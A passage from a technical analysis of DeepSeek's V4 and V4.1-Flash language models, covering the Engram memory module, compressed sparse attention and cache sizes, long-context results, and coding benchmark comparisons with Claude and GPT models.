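| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

The 27-billion-parameter Engram model did better on all 27 benchmarks in the paper, including those not shown here. This is good evidence that Engram helps at this size, even though some of the differences are tiny. The abstract gives a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same test. The results table gives 3.0 for MMLU.

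Engram is a memory module, but it barely improved PopQA, which tests factual recall, while it added five points on BBH, which tests reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Engram freeing up layers. When they compared internal states, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. The Engram model seems to reach the same stage of processing earlier, which leaves it more layers for reasoning.

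The model still relies on the tables for facts. When the researchers switched Engram off after training, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 93% of its score on a reading test where the answers were in the text. The drop on TriviaQA probably overstates Engram's importance, because the model had never learned to work without it.

The coding results are weaker support for the January report's claims about V4. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a three-point gain is about five more problems solved, which could be chance. Most of that gain disappeared with the larger Engram, which also scored slightly lower on MBPP than the model without Engram. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the larger tables needed more training.

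### Finding information in long texts

Cheng and colleagues also trained the 27-billion-parameter models to handle texts of 32,768 tokens. In one test, the models had to find several facts hidden in a long text. The model with Engram scored 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for the model without it.

A model that is better in general also tends to do better on long texts, so the researchers made a second comparison. They tested a copy of the Engram model saved before its main training ended, when its loss was the same as that of the finished ordinary model. It also scored 97.0%, which makes it more likely that the improvement came from Engram itself. The researchers attribute the improvement to attention no longer having to piece together nearby words, which lets it do more with distant ones.

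The increase from 84.2% to 97.0% was one of the larger gains. Finding a single fact was already easy, at 100% without Engram and 99.3% with it. Both models did very poorly at listing common words, scoring 4.5% and 5.9%. The simple average across all eight task types rose from 69.2% to 77.1%. The test texts were about a thirtieth as long as V4's context window.

### The expectation that V4 would use Engram

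Engram seemed about as likely as mHC to be in V4. Liang was again listed as the last author, and DeepSeek published the paper within days of the January report. The test models also used mHC and the Muon training algorithm, both of which V4 has. Later that month, Gülen and Data Party THU connected Engram with MODEL1.

The claim was still online in June, after V4's release. A web page titled *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report* (2026), which is not DeepSeek's own report, states that V4 "adds Engram memory to make 1M-context knowledge retrieval reliable". This is wrong about V4 and misleading about Engram. Engram may free up attention for long texts, but it retrieves knowledge from training and stores none of the user's million tokens.

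DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes no Engram module. It cites the Engram paper in its closing section on future work, where DeepSeek plans to explore "more sparse embedding modules". That phrase fits Engram well, since an embedding is a stored vector for a token or phrase, and a sparse module uses only a few of its vectors at a time. Cheng and colleagues renamed the module "Deep Sparse Embedding" when the paper appeared in July at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

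DeepSeek has not explained why it left Engram out. The most likely reason is timing, because the model has to learn the tables along with its other parameters, and DeepSeek would have had to include them from early in V4's training. In January, a small version of V4 reportedly already existed, while the largest model in the Engram paper had 39.5 billion parameters. The mHC paper, by contrast, mentioned larger training runs inside the company.

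DeepSeek may also have wanted to avoid more risk. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the new attention design "bold" and says the company compensated by keeping many components it had already tested.

### Hash routing in V4

V4 does use a hash function on tokens, and this is easy to confuse with Engram. Unlike V3, V4 has experts even in its first few layers, where a fixed hash function, rather than a trained router, chooses the experts for each token based on its token number. In any one of these layers, for example, the word "return" in a program always goes to the same experts.

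Engram's hash function selects stored vectors, whereas V4's selects expert networks, which then compute an output. The experts for "Wales" receive the model's current state, which depends on the earlier words, so their output can differ after "Princess of" and after "New South". Engram fetches the same vectors for a phrase every time, and only its gate depends on the wider context. V4's hash function also takes only one token at a time as input, so its choice of experts can't depend on a whole phrase.

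Hash routing has one of Engram's advantages, since the server can determine in advance which experts it needs. But fetching them from ordinary memory would be slow, because an expert in V3 has 44 million parameters, compared with 80 for a row in the Engram test model.

### Engram in V4.1-Flash

Chinese readers seem to have been waiting for Engram. 华尔街见闻 headlined its article on the September release *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. The last words mean roughly "Engram is finally in use".

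V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the design largely follows the January paper but is far bigger:

| | January test model | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Engram parameters | 5.7 billion | 196 billion |
| Other parameters | 21 billion | 552 billion |
| Phrase lengths | 2 and 3 tokens | 2, 3 and 4 tokens |
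| Tables per module | 16 | 24 |
| Rows per table | 2.3 million | about 16 million |
| Numbers per row | 80 | 256 |
| Layers with a module | 2 and 15 of 30 | 2 and 15 of 40 |

Engram accounts for about 27% of the parameters that V4.1-Flash leaves unused for each token when generating text, slightly above the 20% to 25% that worked best in the much smaller models. The longer phrases also fit the January results. Four-token phrases slightly worsened a model with a small table, but Cheng and colleagues thought they might help with a larger one.

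DeepSeek made two other changes. It dropped the step that mixes in earlier positions, because the benefit was too small to justify the complexity. It also replaced Adam, the algorithm used to train the tables in January. Adam stores two extra numbers for every parameter during training, which is a lot for 196 billion parameters. The new method stores one, and DeepSeek found that it also worked better. It balances the size of updates across rows and columns with a procedure similar to the one mHC uses for its mixing matrices.

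The tables can sit in ordinary memory, as the January paper had claimed. They take up about 183 GiB, according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Moving them off AMD's MI355X graphics chips lets the model run on two chips instead of four. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* guide describes keeping them on a solid-state drive and loading rows as needed.

It is harder to tell how much Engram improved the model. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches the base version of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. That count excludes Engram's parameters, which raise the fraction to nearly half. DeepSeek also changed the attention, overall structure and training data, so the comparison can't isolate Engram's effect.

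Cheng, Guan and colleagues argue in *Memory Grafting* that learning large memory tables from scratch takes a lot of computing resources and sometimes doesn't work. They propose filling the tables with vectors from an existing model instead.

DeepSeek has kept Engram so far. An update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October has the same architecture. The 华尔街见闻 article also reported that DeepSeek would redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, so even developers who asked for V4-Pro would get a model with Engram.

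### The expanded R1 paper

On 4 January DeepSeek expanded its year-old paper on R1 from 22 pages to 86. The new version gave a fuller account of the training stages, including results for intermediate models, and added material on costs and safety. Much of this had already accompanied the version that Nature published in September 2025.

The update was weak evidence of a new model. It came shortly before the Lunar New Year, and a company has less reason to keep its methods secret once it has something better. But DeepSeek could just have been bringing the public paper into line with the one in Nature.

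V4 uses R1's reinforcement learning method, but another part of its later training is different. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one final model to combine their skills. The final model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. The R1 paper had used a simpler method that went from one model to several, training small models on answers that R1 had written.

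### DeepSeek-OCR 2

On 27 January DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR 2, a small model that turns images of documents into text. Most such models process a page in a fixed order, from the top left to the bottom right, which can mix up the columns of a newspaper. DeepSeek-OCR 2 uses a small language model to arrange the visual information in an order that follows the content. It scored 91.1% on a document-reading benchmark, 3.7 points higher than the first DeepSeek-OCR.

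There were two reasons to connect it with V4. One was the hope that V4 would understand images. The other was that the first DeepSeek-OCR had stored text as an image and recovered it with about 97% accuracy from a tenth as many tokens, which could have been a way to fit very long texts into a model.

V4 did neither. It accepts only text and shortens long texts by compressing the KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4* says only that DeepSeek was working on adding other media.

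V4.1-Flash interprets images using a component that DeepSeek trained from scratch, rather than the one from DeepSeek-OCR 2. The new component is based on the vision transformer, a standard design that divides an image into small patches. The component then merges each three-by-three block of patches into one, so the language model has a ninth as many to process.

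## The claim about very long coding prompts

The January report credited V4 with progress on very long coding prompts. V4 can accept longer prompts than V3.2 because its window holds a million tokens, or about 100,000 lines of code at roughly ten tokens per line. But a large window is only useful if long prompts are affordable to run and the model can find the relevant information in them.

### Sparse attention in V3.2

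With full attention, most earlier tokens get almost no weight. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) first uses a little compute to roughly estimate which tokens matter, then runs the more compute-intensive attention on only those.

The guess comes from a small component called the lightning indexer, which has its own short queries and keys. For the current token *t*, it gives each earlier token *s* a score:

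$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\operatorname{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

Here *k* is the indexer's key for the earlier token, and each indexer head *h* has its own query *q*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a head whose query doesn't match the key adds nothing. The weights *w*, which the model computes from the current token, determine how much each head counts.

Suppose two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If an earlier token's matches with them are 2 and −1, the negative match counts as 0, and the token scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. A token with matches of 0.5 and 3 scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25, so it ranks lower. According to vLLM, V3.2 keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and its attention ignores the rest.

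Scoring an entry takes much less computation than attending to it. In V4-Pro, the indexer has 64 heads with keys of 128 numbers, so scoring one entry takes about 8,000 multiplications. The main attention has 128 heads with keys and values of 512 numbers, so attending to one entry takes about 131,000.

With DSA, computation and memory use still grow with the length of the text. The indexer has to score every earlier token, and the model has to keep the whole KV cache because a token it skips now may be among the best 2,048 later. DSA also makes the cache slightly larger, since the indexer's keys need storage too. V4 reduces both computation and memory use by merging tokens.

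### The two kinds of attention layer in V4

Compressed sparse attention (CSA) merges every four tokens into one cache entry and uses an indexer to select which entries to read. Heavily compressed attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. V4-Pro's first two layers use HCA and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA, for a total of 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers.

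To merge tokens, an HCA layer first computes two lists of 512 numbers for each token *j*: a cache entry *C* and a set of scores *Z*. *DeepSeek-V4* defines the merged entry for block *i* as:

$$C^{\text{merged}}_i=\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}S_j\odot C_j,\qquad S=\operatorname{softmax}(Z+B)$$

The softmax runs over the 128 tokens, separately for each of the 512 numbers. *B* is a learned adjustment for a token's position in the block, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number.

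Each number in the merged entry is therefore a weighted average with its own set of weights. If a block had only four tokens, whose entries began with 2, 4, 6 and 8, weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 would give a merged entry beginning with 4.4, close to the second token's value. The weights for the next number might favour the fourth token instead. A merged entry can keep different features from different tokens, but it can't hold everything in them.

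In a CSA layer, each merged entry draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them. The layer computes two versions of every token's entry, *a* for the token's own group and *b* for the next one:

$$C^{\text{merged}}_i=\sum_{j=4i}^{4i+3}S^a_j\odot C^a_j+\sum_{j=4i-4}^{4i-1}S^b_j\odot C^b_j$$

This time the softmax covers all eight tokens. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* notes that the overlap gives neighbouring groups shared context without adding cache entries. This probably helps when a name or expression is split between two groups.

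CSA merges the indexer's keys in the same way, so the indexer scores only a quarter as many. V4-Pro then reads the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, and V4-Flash reads the top 512. Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

### How DeepSeek's 2025 work pointed to this design

None of the papers DeepSeek published in January 2026 described this kind of attention. Its work from 2025 was a much better guide. In February 2025, DeepSeek researchers and academic colleagues published a method called Native Sparse Attention (NSA). Each NSA layer combines three kinds of attention: one covers merged blocks from the whole text, another covers the original tokens of the most relevant blocks, and the third covers the most recent tokens. The merged blocks overlap by half, as in CSA.

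Unlike V4, NSA has no separate indexer. *StreamIndex* (2026), a paper on running V4's indexer with less memory, also notes this difference. DeepSeek added the indexer in V3.2-Exp but left out the merging and the window of recent tokens, while V4 has all three.

| | NSA | V3.2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selects | Blocks of original tokens | Single tokens | Merged entries |
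| Has a separate indexer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always reads recent tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps all original entries | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows V4's main departure from the earlier designs. NSA and V3.2 save computation but keep an entry for every token, whereas V4 discards the original entries once they leave the window of recent tokens. Nobody could have predicted from the 2025 work that V4 would do this, or that it would include a layer that merges 128 tokens into one. Still, DeepSeek had called V3.2-Exp a step towards its next architecture, and Techzine correctly guessed in January that V4's handling of long prompts built on that model.

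### The work for one token after a million

After a million tokens, each CSA layer in V4-Pro has 250,000 merged entries. The layer's indexer scores all of them, and its attention reads the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and the last 128 tokens. Each HCA layer has about 7,800 merged entries and reads all of them, plus the last 128 tokens.

The selected CSA entries cover about 4,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the text. In a program with ten tokens per line, that is about 400 lines out of 100,000. Each CSA layer selects its own entries afresh for every token the model generates, so the model can attend to many more lines over a whole answer.

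The following estimate adds up the work of all layers for one new token. It assumes that V3.2's indexer has the same number of heads and the same key length as V4-Pro's.

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Entries scored by the indexers | 61 million | 7.5 million |
| Entries read by attention | 125,000 | 281,000 |
| Operations for scoring | 1,000 billion | 123 billion |
| Operations for attention | 35 billion | 74 billion |
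| Operations for the rest of the model | 74 billion | 98 billion |
| Total | 1,109 billion | 295 billion |

V4-Pro's total is 27% of V3.2's, the same figure DeepSeek reports. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek adjusts for the precision of each operation and this estimate does not. The table shows that the saving comes from V4-Pro's indexers, which score only an eighth as many entries as V3.2's. Its attention reads more than twice as many entries as V3.2's, mostly in the HCA layers.

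The advantage depends on the length of the text. At 10,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 119 billion operations for V3.2 and 110 billion for V4-Pro, so the two models need about the same amount of computation.

LMSYS, the group behind the open-source program SGLang, measured how fast V4 generates text after prompts of different lengths. On Nvidia's B200 chips, the speed fell from 199 tokens per second with a 4,000-token prompt to 180 with a 900,000-token prompt. The slowdown is smaller than expected from the operation counts, probably because the chips spend most of their time reading the model's parameters, which takes the same time regardless of prompt length.

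That speed does not include the time V4 needs to process the prompt before it starts to write. During this stage, the indexer must score up to 250,000 entries for each token in a million-token prompt. Storing all the scores for one layer at once would take up to 500 GB at two bytes each. The method in *StreamIndex* avoids this by scoring small parts of the text in turn and keeping only the highest-scoring entries from each.

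In September, DeepSeek still considered prompt processing to take a lot of computation. V4.1-Flash nearly halved that computation by sending most of a prompt's tokens through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

### Storing a million tokens

V3.2 keeps one cache entry of 656 bytes for each token in each of its 61 layers. For a million tokens, that comes to:

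$$61\times 1{,}000{,}000\times 656\text{ bytes}\approx 40\text{ GB}$$

V4-Pro's entries take 584 bytes, but there are far fewer of them:

$$(30\times 250{,}000+31\times 7{,}812)\times 584\text{ bytes}\approx 4.5\text{ GB}$$

This is about 11% of V3.2's cache. The CSA layers account for 97% of it and the HCA layers for almost nothing.

Including the indexer's keys brings the estimate closer to DeepSeek's reported 10%. V3.2 needs about 8 GB for these keys, at one byte per number. V4-Pro needs only about 0.5 GB because it stores each number in four bits, has indexer keys in only half its layers, and keeps one key for every four tokens. The totals are about 48 GB for V3.2 and 5 GB for V4-Pro, a ratio of 10.5%.

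vLLM arrives at 83.9 GiB for V3.2's design and 9.62 GiB for V4's. Its numbers are higher because it assumes two bytes for every number, but the ratio is nearly the same. For V4-Flash there is also a measurement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4*, found that the cache took up 3.73 GB at a million tokens, which fits DeepSeek's figure of 7% of V3.2's cache fairly well.

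The comparison at a million tokens is hypothetical for V3.2, which accepts only 128,000. But V3.2 needs about 6 GB to store 128,000 tokens, which is more memory than V4-Pro needs to store a million.

A smaller cache is especially useful for coding agents, because an agent sends the model the same files and history again at every step. DeepSeek saves the merged entries on disk so that V4 doesn't have to process that text from the start. The uncompressed entries would take about eight times as much space, because every token has one in every layer, but DeepSeek doesn't have to save them. If it saves none, V4-Pro can restore the recent ones by processing the last 7,808 tokens again (128 for each of its 61 layers).

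Most of the cache can also be stored outside the graphics chips, because each CSA layer reads only about a thousand of its 250,000 merged entries at a time. LMSYS moved inactive CSA entries to the server's ordinary memory and reported up to three times the throughput on long texts.

V4.1-Flash's cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek shrank it by having several layers share the same entries and by storing most numbers in four bits. It also dropped HCA and the overlap between groups of tokens, which suggests that neither was essential. Dropping HCA can't have saved much memory, though, because its entries took up little space.

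### Finding information in a long text

*DeepSeek-V4* reports results on two tests with texts of up to a million tokens. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation with many nearly identical requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and must repeat one particular answer. In CorpusQA, it answers questions about large collections of documents, a task DeepSeek considers closer to real use.

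| | V4-Flash-Max | V4-Pro-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 78.7 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA | 60.5 | 62.0 | 71.7 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro was clearly behind Claude and ahead of Gemini on both. DeepSeek ran the tests for all four models itself. It left out GPT-5.4 because many of its requests to OpenAI's API went unanswered.

The 83.5 is probably not V4-Pro's score at a full million tokens. DeepSeek says retrieval is stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. According to an article on Hugging Face, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens on the version of MRCR with eight similar requests, but scores 0.59 at a million. The 83.5 may therefore be an average that includes shorter texts or easier versions of the test. Results with the whole window filled will probably be closer to 0.59.

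Switching reasoning from off to high effort raised V4-Pro's score from 44.7 to 83.3 on MRCR and from 35.6 to 56.5 on CorpusQA. One reason may be that the CSA layers select new entries for every token the model writes, so a model that reasons for thousands of tokens has many more chances to find the right passage than one that answers at once.

DeepSeek gives no V3.2 scores for either test, so these results do not show how much V4 improved. The best comparison is LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. V3.2's base model scored 40.2%, V4-Flash's 44.7% and V4-Pro's 51.5%. Guessing would give about 25%, so V4-Pro's improvement is substantial.

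The cause of the improvement is less clear. DeepSeek put more long documents into V4's training data and raised the length of the training texts in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million. Some of the benchmark's texts are also too long for V3.2's context window, so V4 may have gained points just by being able to read them whole.

### Tests by other researchers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, several of them at Tencent, were developing an add-on that reduces V4-Flash's memory use. They also tested the unmodified model for comparison, so their results are a useful outside check, but they did not test V4-Pro.

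They also ran V4-Flash with most of its detailed memory removed. This version kept all the HCA entries, but kept the prompt's CSA entries only for the last 8,000 tokens.

| Test | Average or set length | V4-Flash | Without distant CSA entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 64,000 | 94.7 | 36.6 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 94.3 | 21.6 |
| RULER | 256,000 | 90.5 | 20.6 |
| RULER | 512,000 | 88.3 | 18.8 |
| LongMemEval | 125,000 | 80.6 | 19.2 |
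| LongMemEval | 500,000 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| LongBench v2 | 46,000 | 68.9 | 50.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 179,000 | 67.6 | 54.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 493,000 | 68.1 | 54.3 |

RULER consists of artificial tasks such as finding facts hidden in unrelated text. V4-Flash's scores stay level up to 128,000 tokens and then fall slowly, which agrees with DeepSeek's account of MRCR. Wang and colleagues also ran MRCR and got 76.0, close to the 78.7 that DeepSeek reports for Flash.

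The results on LongMemEval, which tests recall of details from earlier conversations, are more worrying. V4-Flash's score fell by half when the history grew from 125,000 to 500,000 tokens. The LongBench v2 scores hardly changed with length, perhaps because many of its questions depend on a text's general content.

The last column supports this explanation. Without the distant CSA entries, V4-Flash still answered about half the LongBench v2 questions, but it failed most of the RULER tasks. The HCA layers seem to preserve the gist of a long text, while exact details depend on CSA. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since V4-Flash was never trained to work without those entries. But programming depends heavily on exact details, such as the name of a function or the order of its arguments.

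Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 earlier models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they also became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving short passages, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but V4's results show the same decline.

### Large codebases

There is good evidence that V4 handles long texts better than V3.2, but hardly any of it comes from code. LongBench v2 includes some questions about code repositories, but both DeepSeek and Wang, Zhang and colleagues give only overall scores.

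Finding one fact is also easier than most work on a large program. To fix a bug, a model may have to follow a function call to a second file, a setting to a third and a data format to a fourth. If it follows each link correctly 90% of the time, it follows five in a row only 59% of the time. A model with a high retrieval score can therefore still fail often on real projects.

DeepSeek's coding tests do not measure this ability directly either. The company capped the context at 512,000 tokens, half of V4's window. The model worked as an agent with a command line and a file editor, so it could search a project and open only the files it needed. A good score mainly shows that the model can find and change the right code, perhaps without ever having more than a small part of the project in its context.

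The long window can still help an agent, because the context also has to hold the agent's own work. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. V4 keeps all of its reasoning in conversations that involve tools, so it does not have to work out again why it made a change 50 steps earlier.

Wang and colleagues analysed real requests with more than 64,000 tokens of context and found that the last 8,000 tokens were enough to answer over 90% of them. They don't say how many of these requests involved code, and coding requests that span many files may well be among the exceptions.

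A better test would use whole projects and questions that depend on several files. AI Productivity's *DeepSeek V4's 1M Context Window Tested Against Real Codebases* describes one developer's attempt at this, with projects of 45,000, 180,000 and 520,000 tokens and tasks such as tracing dependencies and isolating bugs. Only the smallest project would fit into V3.2's window, so V4's larger window matters even for projects of ordinary size. But three projects are too few to show how reliable the model is.

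*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for reasoning about entire code repositories, but DeepSeek's main results for V4 include no separate score for this ability. The January claim is therefore well supported for long prompts in general, and plausible but largely untested for long coding prompts.

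## The claim that V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding

The Information's two sources said that V4 had beaten Claude and GPT models in DeepSeek's coding tests by January. Whether the model that DeepSeek released in April beat them depends on the rival's version and the kind of coding. V4-Pro was ahead at short contest problems and about level with Claude at fixing bugs in real software, but it was behind OpenAI's best model at longer tasks.

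### How the coding benchmarks work

LiveCodeBench and Codeforces both use contest problems. Each problem describes a small, exactly defined task, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model has to write a program from scratch that gives the right output on every hidden test within a time limit. LiveCodeBench collects problems from contest websites and records their dates, so testers can choose ones that are too recent to be in a model's training data. A model's LiveCodeBench score is the percentage of problems it solves at the first attempt.

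Codeforces is a website that runs contests and rates the participants, much as chess players have ratings. DeepSeek estimated the rating V4 would have earned in 14 top-division contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems in total. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the method:

1. V4 wrote 32 programs for each problem.
2. DeepSeek drew ten of them at random and submitted them in random order to tests that experts had written.
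3. If one passed, V4 received the median score of the human contestants who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts.
4. The total score gave V4 a rank in the contest, and the rank gave it a rating. DeepSeek averaged this rating over the possible draws and then over the 14 contests.

With ten attempts, a model can solve problems that it usually gets wrong. If only four of the 32 programs are correct, the chance that the draw includes at least one of them is:

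$$1-\frac{\binom{28}{10}}{\binom{32}{10}}\approx 0.80$$

So a model that is right one time in eight would still solve this problem in about 80% of draws, though its score would be lower if it failed a few times first. Human contestants can resubmit too, so this is a reasonable way to estimate a rating. But someone who wants working code at the first attempt will get less out of V4 than its rating suggests.

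SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair existing software. It has 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, and human engineers checked that each one was clear and solvable. The model gets the whole project and the problem report, and must fix the code. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the project's other tests still pass. SWE-bench Multilingual has similar tasks in other programming languages. SWE-bench Pro has longer, harder tasks that often require changes to several files.

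Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a model a command line and 89 tasks, such as compiling an old program or repairing a badly configured server. Automatic tests check the results. Models work as agents in this benchmark and the SWE-bench family, and DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps per task in both.

### V4 against the models of April

DeepSeek compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released after the January report. "Max" marks the highest reasoning effort, and a dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

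| Benchmark | V4-Flash-Max | V4-Pro-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | 3052 | 3206 | – | 3168 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 91.6 | 93.5 | 88.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | 73.3 | 76.2 | 77.5 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (%) | 52.6 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 79.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

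V4-Pro won both contest benchmarks, but each win was over only one of the two companies named in January. The Codeforces rating would put it 23rd among human contestants, according to DeepSeek. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is small, though. If Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, a contestant with 38 more points should finish ahead of the other about 55% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-38/400}}\approx 0.55$$

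The 0.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is one task out of 500. With that many tasks, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 were level.

V4-Pro scored about two points below both rivals on SWE-bench Pro. DeepSeek's April announcement called it the best open model on agentic coding benchmarks, although two other open Chinese models had scored higher on SWE-bench Pro.

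V4-Pro's clearest loss to GPT was on Terminal-Bench, where it solved about six fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 and about two more than Opus 4.6. Some of the benchmark's tasks have faulty environments, and DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scored higher, about 72%, on a checked subset. It gives no rival's score on that subset, so the higher score doesn't change the comparison.

V4's lead in contests also depends heavily on reasoning effort. With reasoning off, V4-Pro's LiveCodeBench score falls from 93.5% to 56.8%, which is 32 points below Opus 4.6. Its SWE-bench Verified score falls much less, from 80.6% to 73.6%. This is probably because a contest problem often requires finding one clever idea before writing any code, while an agent repairing software can make progress by opening files and running tests. The January report gave no test settings, and different settings could easily have changed which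 model won on contest problems.

Model versions are also easy to mix up. The summary on the website *DeepSeek V4 Benchmarks* (2026) compares V4-Pro's Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench scores with those of "Claude Opus 4.7", but the numbers belong to Opus 4.6. The site's full table has the right name.

### V4 against the models of January

When The Information published its article, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's was GPT-5.2.

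The released V4-Pro was very probably better at contest problems than the older Claude and GPT models. It beat their successors, Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5.4 on Codeforces, and the older models are unlikely to have done better.

V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5 at fixing bugs. It scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and *DeepSeek V4 vs Claude Opus 4.5 for coding* (Ineza, 2026) lists Opus 4.5 at 80.9% on SWE-bench. Ineza's post appeared on a software company's blog two weeks before V4 was released, so only its score for Claude is useful here.

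The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less complete. *DeepSeek-V4* states that V4-Pro-Max did better than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks and that V4-Flash-Max roughly matched it. DeepSeek counts LiveCodeBench and Codeforces as reasoning benchmarks, so this fits the contest results, but the statement doesn't cover bug fixing or command-line work.

### DeepSeek's test on its own engineers' work

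The January claim was about internal tests, and DeepSeek published the results of one in April. More than 50 of its engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks from their own work. The tasks included adding features, fixing bugs, reorganising code and diagnosing faults, using tools such as PyTorch, CUDA, Rust and C++. Each came with the original project, a working environment and a human-written scoring guide. DeepSeek kept 30 after filtering for quality.

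| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| V4-Pro-Max | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking | 73% | 22 |
| Best model in the test | 80% | 24 |

DeepSeek gives only the percentages, but they all correspond to whole numbers of tasks. V4-Pro was one task behind Opus 4.5, and two behind the same model with thinking switched on. With so few tasks, the margin of error for V4-Pro's score is very wide:

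$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.667\times 0.333}{30}}\approx 0.17$$

V4-Pro's success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. The test can't show whether V4-Pro or Opus 4.5 was better.

Even the six-task lead over Sonnet 4.5 may not be statistically significant. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro "significantly outperforms" Sonnet, but testing this requires knowing which tasks each model solved, and DeepSeek does not give those results. If V4-Pro solved all 14 of the tasks Sonnet solved and six others, two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. If Sonnet solved two tasks that V4-Pro failed, the figure rises to about 11%.

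The test may also favour V4. DeepSeek's engineers chose the tasks, and V4's training data may have included some of the company's own code. DeepSeek also discarded about 85% of the tasks without explaining how it judged their quality. If it had already seen V4's results, the selection could have helped V4, even unintentionally.

Despite these possible advantages, V4-Pro did not beat Opus 4.5, which is the most direct evidence against a strong reading of the January claim. DeepSeek had more than three months to improve V4 after The Information's article, so the January version is unlikely to have beaten Opus 4.5 on these 30 tasks if the April version didn't. V4 could still have beaten Opus 4.5 on another internal test, and it is unclear whether this one existed by January.

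DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes V4-Pro as approaching the level of Opus 4.5 in the internal evaluation, and as slightly worse than the best closed models on public agent benchmarks. Hugging Face's article on V4 put V4-Pro on a par with the best closed models at agent work, citing results including the 30 tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. Asked whether it was ready to be their main coding model, compared with other leading models, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents complained about trivial mistakes, misreadings of vague prompts and occasional overthinking.

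These answers suggest that V4-Pro was good enough for professional work, and DeepSeek had reason to find out, since its staff would be using it. But employees may be generous about their own company's product, and a model can be good enough to use every day without being better than Claude.

### Independent tests of the April model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), published an evaluation of V4-Pro a week after the model's release. It included two software engineering tests, SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language.

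| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |

V4-Pro was much closer to GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, than to Opus 4.6. CAISI measured its score on SWE-bench Verified at more than six points below the one DeepSeek reports. CAISI notes that it tends to get lower scores than other testers on this benchmark for every model, probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. The gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 is therefore more informative, and it was 0.2 points in DeepSeek's table and five in CAISI's.

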